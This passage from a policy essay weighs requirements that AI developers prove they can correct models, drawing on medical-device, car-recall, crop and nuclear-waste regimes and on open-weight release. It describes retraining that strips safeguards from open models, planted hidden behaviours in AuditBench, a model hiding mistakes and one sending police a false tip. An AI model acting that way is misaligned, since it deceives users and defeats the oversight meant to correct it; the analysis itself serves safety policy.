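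Section 524B is probably the closest precedent for a correctability requirement. The maker must submit the evidence to the FDA before sale, the FDA can refuse the application, and failing to provide patches afterwards is an offence. But the FDA judges plans and processes. It does not run a seeded-fault test, which would involve planting a flaw in a device such as a pump, without telling the maker's engineers what it is, and timing how long they take to fix it.

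Security flaws also suit this approach better than most AI faults do. When a researcher reports one, engineers can usually trace it to particular lines of code, rewrite them and check that the attack no longer works. The FDA can reasonably assume that a competent maker with a good process will find a fix, but that assumption would be much riskier for a model that hides its mistakes.

### A repair approved in advance

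The FDA normally requires a new application for a significant change to a medical device. The wait for approval is awkward for AI devices, which their makers may want to retrain often. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its first application and can then make them without applying again, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

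Suppose a company makes software that watches the heart rate and blood pressure of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one is about to deteriorate. It gives too many false alarms, and the company expects to reduce them later by retraining the model on data from more hospitals. Its plan would have three parts:

- A description of the change. The company will retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, for the same kinds of patient and the same use.
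- A protocol. This sets out where the new data will come from, how the company will retrain the model, what tests the new version must pass and how users will receive it. The new version might have to catch at least 90% of deteriorations and give at least 20% fewer false alarms, in hospitals whose data the company did not use for training.
- An impact assessment. This covers what could go wrong, such as the new version missing more deteriorations in elderly patients, and how the protocol guards against it.

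A year later the company retrains the model. If the new version catches 92% of deteriorations and gives 30% fewer false alarms, the company can release it immediately. If it catches only 88%, the company records the failure and keeps using the old version, even if the new one gives far fewer false alarms. If the company decides that the software should also predict deterioration a day ahead, it needs a new application, because the FDA never agreed to that use.

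An AI developer could agree on a similar plan for jailbreaks. It might commit to retraining its safety filter within a day of a report, and to releasing the new filter only if it blocks 99% of attempts with unseen variants of the jailbreak and no more than a set share of harmless requests. The plan could also shorten the new risk assessment that the EU's code of practice may require after a large change, because much of the work would already be done.

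The plan covers only changes that the maker can describe in advance. An AI developer could specify how it would update a filter, but not how it would retrain a model to remove a behaviour that nobody has discovered. The FDA's plans are also optional. A maker without one can still sell its device, but goes through the slower process to change it.

### Five years of security updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, extends the duty to provide updates to most products that contain software and connect to a network or another device, from baby monitors to operating systems. The Act set its reporting duties to start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties to start on 11 December 2027.

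A maker must design the product so that security updates can fix flaws. Where appropriate, these updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. The maker must handle flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, or the product's expected life if that is shorter. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours, and deliver a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

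Under the Act, the makers of most products assess their own compliance. A maker has to correct, withdraw or recall a product that does not comply. These duties concern cybersecurity, so they might cover some jailbreaks, but they would not cover a chatbot that flatters its users. The Act also leaves out many services that run entirely online, which is how most people use AI.

The support period is the most useful idea here for AI. A developer could prove at release that it can correct a model, then dismiss the team that knows how. A minimum support period would prevent this, but five years may be too long, since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after launching it. A regulator might instead require the developer to support a model for as long as it remains available, and to give customers a set notice period before ending support.

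The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software that businesses use in their products. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain flaws and incidents, but it does not face fines. A company that sells a product containing the free software has all of a manufacturer's duties for that product, even if somebody else wrote the software.

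### The Tesla Autopilot recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million US cars with Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Before the recall, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had investigated the system for more than two years. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* reports at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused Autopilot in foreseeable ways.

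Tesla sent its remedy to the cars as a software update. The update enlarged the warnings to inattentive drivers on some models and suspended Autopilot for a week for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or signs away from motorways. To reduce confusion about whether the car was steering itself, it offered a simpler way to switch the system on.

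Manufacturers can send out a remedy without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA can then open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy works, and it did so in April 2024 (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sets out the agency's doubts about the Autopilot recall. When NHTSA engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in the timing of warnings between updated and older cars. The simpler way of switching on Autopilot was off by default in cars already on the road, but drivers could change that setting even while driving. Tesla had also altered one part of the remedy after releasing it and issued other updates for related kinds of crash without including them in the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving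 safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

Repaired cars might have crashed even more often without the remedy, so twenty crashes do not prove that it failed. In its letter, NHTSA therefore asked for the miles driven on Autopilot each week, with and without the remedy. If repaired cars had 20 crashes in 500 million miles and unrepaired cars had 4 in 100 million, both groups would have the same crash rate, and the remedy would have made no visible difference. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes its main changes would prevent.

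An AI regulator should ask for the same kinds of figures. But a developer that corrects a hosted model for everyone at once has no unrepaired group to compare against. If the fault is mild enough to leave some users with the old version for a few days, the developer could release the correction in stages and compare the two groups.

The inquiry has been slow. Autopilot was still under investigation in October 2025, according to CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software*, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry since. NHTSA took more than four years to close another investigation, into Teslas that braked unexpectedly, and concluded that the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). An AI developer might replace its model several times before such an inquiry ended.

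### How many products a recall reaches

Regulators often measure a recall by its completion rate, the share of affected products that the maker has repaired, replaced or taken back. The rate depends heavily on how much effort the owner has to make.

| Recalled products | Share corrected |
|---|---|
| US consumer goods already in buyers' hands | About 6% |
| US cars, on average | About 75% |
| Tesla's Autopilot recall, by the end of March 2024 | 89.7% |
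| Tesla's Autopilot recall, by the end of 2025 | 98.8% |
| Waymo's school bus recall, within 12 days | 100% |

The figure for consumer goods comes from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which presented it at a workshop in 2017. The rate was about 65% when stock still with manufacturers and shops was included. People throw away cheap goods, forget where they bought them, or never hear about the recall. Car owners are easier to find because cars are registered, but many don't get round to visiting a garage.

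Tesla sent the fix to the cars, so owners did not have to visit a garage, but about 24,000 cars still lacked it after two years, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Waymo owns its driverless taxis, so it did not need the cooperation of other owners. A developer with a hosted model is in a similar position.

A high completion rate shows that most of the recalled products received the fix, but not that the fix worked. Tesla's remedy, for example, reached nearly every recalled car while the regulator was still trying to find out whether it was effective.

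### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall concerned taxis driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The taxis' software relies heavily on machine learning, so this recall was more like correcting an AI model than most recalls are.

The company wrote a software fix, validated it, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour, all from before the fix was complete, and no collisions. The recall, filed on 10 December, was mainly a formal record of a repair finished more than three weeks earlier.

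The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. On 12 January 2026 at least one Waymo taxi was among six vehicles that passed a stopped school bus there, according to NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

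The fix may still have had an effect. The period after it was longer than the period before, and schools may have watched more closely once the problem was in the news. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). A later change may have solved the problem, or drivers and police may be reporting it less often.

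Still, Waymo had almost everything an AI regulator might require. It knew about the fault, could reproduce the situation in tests, controlled every vehicle, and delivered the fix in 12 days. But the fix passed Waymo's validation even though it didn't stop the taxis from driving past school buses. A year later, NHTSA was still trying to establish the cause.

A regulator that had relied on Waymo's validation would have treated the problem as fixed in November 2025. Outside testers could have staged stops with different buses, road layouts and lighting, much as AI testers try variants of a jailbreak. NHTSA could also have scheduled a check for a month after the fix. By then, the reports from Austin would have given it reason to doubt the repair.

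### When engineers can find the cause

A repair can be much easier when engineers know what is broken. In some 2023 Teslas, excess voltage could damage parts on a circuit board and disable the power steering. Tesla addressed the problem with a software update, and complaints fell markedly. NHTSA closed its investigation in June 2026 but continued to monitor the remedy, according to the Chinese outlet 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026).

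In that case, investigators could connect the failure to a component, explain why the update should help, and check whether the complaints fell. With Autopilot, the fault lay partly in how drivers reacted to the system, so Tesla could not find it by inspecting the car. The same is true of a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, since the same answer may not harm someone else.

Ordinary software fixes can fail too. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a query into a Ford recall in which dealers had updated the software of cars whose rear-view cameras could freeze. Five owners had complained that the picture still froze after the repair. The query may find a simple mistake in the update or a second cause. Engineers can look for both by examining the code and the camera, but the developer of an AI model often has nothing comparable to examine.

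### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide the best recall statistics for products that contain AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by loss of a function or a late response.

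About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The true share may be lower, because the FDA had authorised many of the devices only recently, leaving little time for late recalls. Even so, monitoring should probably be most intensive soon after release. Devices without any reported clinical validation were recalled more often, so testing the devices on patients first might have revealed some of the faults.

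The study doesn't show how well AI makers repair their products. A medical recall often means correcting a device where it is, perhaps with a software update, so many of the recalls may have been successful repairs. Some may have had nothing to do with the AI. And a device may never have been recalled because its maker looks less hard for faults. If an AI regulator counted recalls against developers, it would give them a reason not to look for faults.

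### Modified crops that nobody can gather up

A genetically modified plant can spread its pollen and seeds beyond the field, and it cannot be updated after release. The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC, on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, states that the effects of a release may be irreversible.

Before release, an applicant must assess the risks to health and the environment, provide a monitoring plan, and explain how it would control the organism in an emergency. National authorities examine the application, and other EU countries can object if it is for commercial sale. Consent for commercial sale lasts at most ten years, after which the holder must apply for renewal. If new evidence of danger appears, the holder must act on it immediately and inform the authorities, who can restrict or end the release.

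The directive also favours a step-by-step approach, in which researchers begin in a contained space such as a greenhouse, move to small field trials, and expand only if the earlier results support it. This limits the harm an unexpected fault can do and produces evidence while the organism can still be contained.

None of this proves that the applicant could remove an organism once it had spread. StarLink, a modified maize, shows how hard that can be. US regulators had approved it only for purposes such as animal feed, but in 2000 it turned up in taco shells. Companies recalled about 300 food products, and StarLink's developer helped buy back the crop. StarLink had covered less than 1% of US maize fields, yet American mills kept testing grain for it until 2008.

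For crops, the law mainly requires proof of safety before release, because it cannot rely on repair afterwards. It allows some applicants to release a product they will never be able to recall, provided they show that it is safe enough.

### Nuclear waste that France must be able to retrieve

France plans to bury its most dangerous nuclear waste about 500 metres underground near the village of Bure, in a project called Cigéo. A 2006 law requires the disposal to remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the site or to reconsider earlier choices and change course.

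That includes being able to take the waste out again. The site must begin with a pilot phase, during which all the waste packages must remain easy to retrieve. Before the project goes ahead in full, the operator must physically demonstrate retrieval through trials on part of the site. Later, only another act of parliament can authorise the final closure.

Collingridge would have recognised the idea, although he distrusted projects this large and with such long lead times. Reversibility costs money because the tunnels have to stay accessible and the waste packages have to remain intact enough to move. France accepted that cost without knowing why a later generation might want the waste back. Croy thought people could not properly value this kind of flexibility.

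The trial is the useful feature for AI. A developer could give a new model to a limited group of customers, withdraw it from all of them on a day the regulator chooses, and restore it afterwards. Wider release would depend on the result. The trial would show whether the developer knew where its model was running, before many people depended on it.

### Which features carry over to AI

| Feature | Where it comes from | Value for AI models |
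|---|---|---|
| An audited update process and a record of versions in use | UN Regulation 156 | High for hosted models |
| Times from finding a flaw to patching it, and from patch to installation | FDA recommendations under section 524B | High |
| Repairs approved in advance, with tests they must pass | FDA change control plans | High for filters, low for faults nobody can yet describe |
| A minimum support period | Cyber Resilience Act | High, but the length needs adapting |
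| An official check of whether the remedy worked | NHTSA's recall queries | High, if it comes within weeks |
| Completion rate | Vehicle and consumer recalls | Low for hosted models, which a developer can usually update all at once |
| Gradual release and a consent that expires | Directive 2001/18/EC | High when withdrawal may be impossible |
| A trial withdrawal before full use | France's nuclear waste law | High for hosted models |

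Most of these rules test whether a company is set up to make repairs. None requires it to prove that every future repair will succeed, because car makers and device manufacturers could hardly sell anything under such a rule. This supports a modest AI rule that would require a developer to have a working update process, a rehearsed plan for withdrawing the model and a record of who is running which version.

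But a good process for issuing fixes is worth less for AI than for most other products. The FDA can accept a patching plan as reasonable evidence because engineers who receive a report of a security flaw usually find and fix it. Developers of AI models have no such record with hidden behaviours, and in the AuditBench experiments an investigating agent often failed to identify faults that researchers had planted. An AI regulator that copied section 524B could approve a developer that was able to send a correction to every user within an hour but couldn't identify what needed correcting. The regulator would also have to test whether developers can diagnose faults, which the older regimes never needed to do.

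## What the requirement would mean for open weights

No developer can correct every copy of an open-weight model, so a strict rule requiring proof of correctability would ban the open release of every model it covered. A regulator has to decide whether it wants that result or would accept some other protection in place of correction.

### Why a recall fails

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in March and learns in June that the model is very good at breaking into hospital computers. A regulator orders a recall, and the company deletes its download page the same day.

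By the time an open-weight model needs correcting, copies of it are widespread. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone with a copy can post it on another site or pass it on privately.

Many of the copies also differ from the original. Users train a model further, compress it to run on cheaper computers, or merge it with other models. Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A site that searched for files identical to the recalled ones would miss all of these altered copies. Researchers have developed tests that can show whether one model descends from another, but running them on every model on a large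 site would take a lot of work.

Other copies run on private computers and send nothing back to the developer. Nobody has a list of them, so the developer could not work out what share had been corrected, as car makers do in a recall. Cloud companies in other countries may also be selling access to the model, and the regulator has no power over them unless their governments help.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Users had already downloaded it, and they posted copies that stayed online.

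### What a developer can still do

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the power to withdraw a model or improve its safeguards as "lost permanently" once the weights are released. That is true for anyone determined to keep the old version. The developer can still influence everyone else by removing the model from the main sites, publishing a warning and offering a corrected version.

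How much the requirement would achieve depends on whether the people using the model want the fault fixed. If an open-weight model gives wrong doses for a medicine, the clinics that run it will want the correction, and a warning may reach most of them. If the fault is that the model is good at breaking into hospital computer systems, criminals will keep the old version because it can do that.

A developer can also restrict use of a model through its licence. The Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a security review of any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to offer the model as a service. Large cloud companies will probably comply with such a term, but criminals won't. A developer can put stricter terms on its next version, though it may be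 unable to change the terms for copies people already have.

The largest open-weight models are hard to run at home. GLM-5.3, for example, needs at least 217 GB of memory (Cornelißen, 2026), far more than an ordinary laptop has. Many users will therefore rent access from a cloud company that a regulator may be able to oversee.

### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

If safeguards were part of the weights, every copy would carry them. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and this can undo the safeguards.

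Tamirisa and colleagues (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) tried to make safeguards survive harmful retraining by training models against simulated attempts at it. They used the method to limit models' knowledge about weapons and to preserve their refusal of harmful requests, and reported that it was the first to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried.

According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of this kind of defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. A step can use more than one example, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the other teams' results are clearly worse. Evaluations including one by Qi and colleagues in 2024 found that a defence could resist one version of an attack and fail against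 another. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Even a defence that lasted thousands of training steps might not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable training data might be harder to get, but nobody knows how much that would slow an attacker.

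*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a more promising approach, filtering dangerous material out of the original training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this greatly reduced models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons, and that the models resisted thousands of steps of retraining. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

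A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The model could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An attacker would have to find the right document first, and a model trained without material on the subject may be worse at searching for it. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

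Filtering seems to work best on whole technical fields. It has done less to change general behaviour, such as whether a model produces toxic text, and OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering, like a removable module, works only against dangers the developer foresaw.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is an especially hard case for filtering because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot announced that it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cuts covered the training data and the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Moonshot said it was trying not to publish weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

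*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also brought it below DeepSeek's model, so Moonshot met its goal on this test. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so people who download open models can get much more hacking ability from Moonshot than they could in the summer.

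Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Leaving material out of that later training could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned, so the cuts may have had a limited effect.

The 81% score was also measured on the model as Moonshot released it. An attacker could train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot left out, so a regulator would want to know the score after a skilled team had tried this.

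### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on problems from hacking competitions.

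The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" level of risk in both fields. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what was already available. Another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company concluded that it could release the weights.

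Evidence that a model is acceptable to release even if nobody ever corrects it could replace proof of correctability. OpenAI could not show that it would be able to correct gpt-oss after release, so it used a test to try to provide this evidence instead. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

OpenAI ran the tests itself, which weakens the evidence, although its training methods were probably better than most attackers'. The tests also measured deliberate misuse, so they could have missed a fault such as a tendency to hide mistakes from users.

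The third weakness is that people keep finding ways to make the same weights more capable. Casper and colleagues point out that a little further training, or letting a model reason for longer, has raised some models' abilities well above what their developers advertised. A model that passes in 2026 will still be in circulation in 2028, when attackers may have better tools. A developer therefore has to leave a margin for methods that do not exist yet, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

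### What openness is worth

A ban would do a lot of harm, including to research on correction. The AuditBench experiments and Deeb and Roger's relearning test both used open-weight models. Few outside researchers could have run them on a model whose weights a company kept secret.

Open weights also let people repair a model themselves. A hospital that found its model misreading one kind of scan could retrain its own copy without waiting for the developer. It could keep using that copy even if the developer retired the model or went out of business. AISI lists this stability as a benefit of open weights, so some customers have reason to choose them precisely because the developer cannot recall them.

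Governments have a similar reason to want open-weight models. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to the model within hours. No government could have taken away copies of an open-weight model that those customers were running themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, training data and code, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

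Competition from open models gives customers cheaper choices. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.AI model. Attackers would benefit from the lower price too.

Defenders use open models as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into the company in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

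### When it pays to wait

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. If people will learn more about the costs later, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out, because they can still decide to develop the land once they know more.

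The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a model that is 90% likely to be safe. It can publish the weights now, or host the model first and publish them only if no serious fault appears. Open weights are worth 10 in each of two periods if the model is safe, and hosting is worth 6 in the first. If the model turns out to be dangerous after open release, the world loses H in the second period. If the developer finds the fault while hosting, it withdraws the model, and the second period is worth nothing.

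| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it has a serious fault (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − H | 19 − 0.1H |
| Host first, then open if no fault appears | 6 + 10 = 16 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 15 |

Hosting first gives up 4 in benefits and avoids an expected loss of 0.1H, so it is better when H is more than 40. When H is 100, opening now is worth 9 and hosting first is worth 15.

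This assumes that hosting always reveals the fault. If hosting reveals it only with probability d, the developer will sometimes publish a dangerous model anyway, and the value of hosting first falls to 15 − 0.1(1 − d)H. Hosting first is then better than opening now only when dH is more than 40. If hosting reveals half of all serious faults, H must be more than 80.

The developer could also host the model permanently. If hosting is worth 6 in each period, except that a faulty model is worth nothing in the second, the expected value is 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. Hosting the model for a trial period before opening it is worthwhile only if the trial is good at finding faults. If the trial reveals 90% of faults, hosting first is the best of the three choices for any H between about 44 and 360. If it reveals only half, hosting first is never the best choice. Opening at once is better when H is below 76,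 and hosting permanently is better when H is above 76.

Trial periods before the release of weights are currently short. Cornelißen reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. A researcher at Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Moonshot's trial period for Kimi K3.1 Pro was at most 12 days. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, so a two-week trial could easily miss a fault like that.

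Z.AI had also added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. A hosted trial with all three protections running could make the model look safer than the version people download. It would also miss dangers that appear only after retraining, unless the developer let outsiders retrain the model during the trial. Casper and colleagues suggest a hosted retraining service with few restrictions on the training data, so that the developer can see realistic misuse.

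A trial is also of little use if nobody acts on the results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that British and American government evaluators ran on Kimi K3 while Moonshot was hosting it, before the weights were due on 27 July 2026. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot still published the weights. The release may have been reasonable, since the model was well behind the best American ones at hacking, but the evaluators had no power to stop it either way.

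### How large is the loss?

People who agree with this arithmetic can still disagree about H. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos model had leaked in April 2026. He had reasoned that GLM-5.3 reached a similar level of hacking ability, and that little had visibly changed in the month after its weights came out.

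A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely kept his view but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might understate the disruption ahead. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Lambert replied that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and that criminals still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

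This experience is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about hacking, but it covers only a few months. It is also weak evidence about biological weapons, because software companies cannot protect everyone from them by sending out a patch, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

H should also include only the harm that a release adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents little. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss, and Moonshot's aim for Kimi K3.1 Pro depended on a similar idea. But if every developer uses this comparison, each release might add only a little to what is already available, and the total increase after ten releases could still be large, with no single developer responsible.

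### What one country's rule can achieve

A national rule would have a limited effect, because foreign developers may soon publish models similar to the ones it blocks. How soon depends on how far open models are behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

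The gap may be wider for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's data to estimate that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by six to seven months, while AISI found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models. Public tests may also overstate how strong open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. These comparisons leave out closed models that companies have not released.

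A US rule that blocked Ergo would have withheld a model weaker than the Chinese one Americans could already download. The rule would matter more if an American company wanted to release the weights of a model as strong as its best hosted ones. At the recent pace, blocking that release would delay comparable open weights by perhaps three to seven months.

Suppose such a release would cause a loss of 240 spread evenly over two years, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after four months. The US rule would prevent only the first four months of harm, or a loss of 40. In the earlier example, waiting stops being better than opening the weights now when the loss it prevents falls to 40, even if hosting reveals every fault.

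A gap of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. This helps most with flaws that people can patch. It would help much less with a model that could design a pathogen, unless governments used the time to prepare vaccines or tighten laboratory controls.

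The best open models now come from China, so Chinese rules could have a larger effect than American ones. InternetUA reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restricting exports of automated tools for finding vulnerabilities. If the controls covered published weights, they could limit the hacking ability of open models more than an American ban would. An agreement between the two countries would limit it further, because neither government would have to worry that the other's developers would publish what its own had withheld.

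### Four possible rules for open weights

A government could ban open release above a certain level of risk. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban on models above a certain size would be easy to enforce, but it could stop harmless releases, and Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047 would apply to it. A better threshold would depend on what a model can do after a skilled team has tried to make it dangerous. The case for a ban is strongest for biological weapons, where the possible loss is enormous and hosting may not reveal the danger in time.

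Requiring a hosted release before the weights are released would fit what Moonshot and Z.AI already do. The EU applies a similar step-by-step approach to genetically modified crops. To be worth the delay, the hosted trial would have to last months rather than days, let outside testers retrain the model, and end with an enforceable decision. A small developer may be unable to afford to host a large model for that long, so a regulator might let a cloud company run the trial.

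A third rule would replace proof of correctability with proof that the model is safe enough even if nobody ever corrects it. The developer would have to assume that users will remove every filter, retrain the weights and connect the model to the internet. Outsiders would repeat OpenAI's worst-case test, compare the result with open models that people can already download, and leave a margin for better attack methods. Small and moderately capable models could probably pass. The proof would become harder as models improved, so a developer that passed with one model might fail with the next.

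This proof would also have to cover faults that harm the model's users. A regulator could be more lenient about these faults, because users have a reason to install a corrected version. It might accept a plan for publishing fixes and warning users, much as the Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards.

The last possibility is to regulate the companies that host open-weight models. A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro can add filters, monitor misuse and switch the model off, even though Moonshot cannot recall the weights. A regulator could require the company to prove that it can do these things, just as it would require of a developer that hosts its own model. It could also require sites such as Hugging Face to remove a recalled model and warn any downloaders they can identify.

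Duties on hosts would protect many ordinary users without restricting research much. They would do little to stop a criminal group that owns its computers or rents them in a country without such a rule. If a model could help such a group cause a catastrophe, the regulator would have to prevent its weights from being published.

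## Choosing a rule

A regulator that blocked the publication of the most dangerous weights would still have to decide what to require of developers that host their models. It could choose among five rules.

| Rule | What the developer must show | Main cost | Whom it could exclude | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | Nothing beyond current law | Harm from faults nobody was ready to correct | Nobody | No need to |
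| Shutdown capability | It can switch the model off everywhere | Drills, and fallbacks for customers | Few hosts | Rehearse one easy scenario |
| Certified correction process | It has the staff, records and procedures to make and check repairs | Regular audits | Small firms without compliance staff | Write good procedures and ignore them |
| Repair of test faults | Its team can find and repair planted faults | Weeks of specialist work, and secure access to the weights | Small developers | Practise on the tester's favourite kinds of fault |
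| Proof for any future fault | No possible fault would defeat it | The benefits of every model kept off the market | Everyone | Define "repair" loosely |

### Leaving the law as it is

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks safety is the developers' job. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." If the law stays as it is, nobody has to pay for drills or audits, and the law keeps no firm out of the market.

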